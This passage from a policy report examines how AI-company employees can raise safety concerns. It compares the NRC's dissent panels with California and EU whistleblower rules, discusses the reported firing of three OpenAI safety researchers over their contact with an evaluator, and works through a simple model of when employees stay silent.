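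7. The employee can appeal to one of the agency's top officials. The agency publishes a summary of the outcome, and the employee can ask it to release the case file.

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that important equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his argument, and then his appeal, in 2014. Peck still got a panel review, written reasons and a record that outsiders could later examine, and few of the AI employees in this report got as much.

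Employees may fear reprisal even at an agency that invites disagreement. In 2018 an internal NRC study of reprisal described employees who believed that formally disagreeing had damaged their careers, and others who kept quiet because they expected the same. Employees who use the procedure can't stay anonymous, because they have to explain their objection to a panel. Some reprisals, such as a slightly worse appraisal or a missed promotion, may also be hard to prove.

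AI companies would need a much faster procedure than the NRC's, which can take months over a case. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6.2 Astra within about seven weeks of shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI could start with its safety cases. A researcher could file an objection to a particular step in a safety case, and a panel including one member chosen by the researcher could have three working days to answer it before the work began. The company would still make the final decision, and unlike the NRC, it would have a commercial interest in the outcome.

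### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. According to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

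The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's board and its safety committees. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that he believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests.

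On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders said that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They did not specify the breach in their statement, which Financial Express quoted in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said the company was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI also agreed with the researchers that companies should keep models open to monitoring, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

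The timing fits both accounts. All three had posted about AI safety in the weeks before, and on 10 September Balesni had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent, so OpenAI might have fired them to silence critics. But on 11 September Korbak had written that he was glad OpenAI let him say how unhappy he was with much of what it did, and OpenAI is not known to have punished Marcus Williams, who gave a much higher estimate of the danger. The company also has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves it, particularly when attackers may want to steal its models. OpenAI has kept the evidence private, and without it there is no good reason to be confident in either account.

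An outside investigator could learn more by checking how OpenAI treated people on product teams who sent similar material to partners. The dismissals would look like retaliation if OpenAI had only warned those people, but its explanation would be much stronger if it had fired them too.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they probably made other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators. The researchers made this point in their letter, and research on why employees stay silent suggests that they judge the danger of speaking up by what happens to colleagues. This is a problem for the plan to place outside evaluators inside the companies, because evaluators learn a great deal from conversations with staff.

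A researcher who gave METR confidential evidence of a danger without permission would probably have no protection under SB 53 or the bill in Congress, because both list public authorities and people inside the company as recipients, and METR is a private nonprofit. Lawmakers could fix this by adding approved evaluators to the list. Companies could protect staff sooner by stating in writing what they may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

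### Which protections address fear, and which address futility?

Bans on retaliation, bans on contracts that silence employees, anonymous hotlines and compensation address fear by making punishment less likely or less harmful.

Suppose an employee has a 2 per cent chance of changing a decision, values that change at 100 units, and faces a 40 per cent chance of a punishment that would do them 20 units of harm. By the rough formula for speaking up, the expected benefit is 2 and the expected harm is 8, so the employee keeps quiet. A law that compensated the employee for three quarters of the harm would reduce the expected harm to 2, the break-even point. A procedure that raised the chance of success to 8 per cent would also reach break-even, as would compensating for half of the harm and doubling the chance of success. Lawmakers have worked almost entirely on reducing the harm to employees who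 speak up, and may achieve more by modestly improving how companies have to respond.

Measures that address the futility of raising a concern require someone to answer it. California's monthly updates are a weak version, because a company can report every month that it has decided to do nothing. The quarterly summaries are more useful, since they go to directors who can overrule a manager. The NRC's panels go further, because people who did not make the original decision must give written reasons. Anonymity can weaken all of these measures, because a panel finds it harder to question someone it can't identify.

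A report to a regulator helps most when the regulator can act on it. California's attorney general can seek fines, but a $1 million fine is tiny for a company with billions in revenue. The European Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, and can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. An alarmed employee therefore has more reason to think a report to the Commission could matter, although it would not necessarily stop the company from using the model internally in California.

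None of these channels suits an employee who thinks that every company is moving too fast. A manager, a panel or a state attorney general can deal with a skipped test or a weak sandbox, but none of them can slow down the company's rivals. This is probably why more than a thousand people signed a public request to the US government, a step that no whistleblower law provides for.
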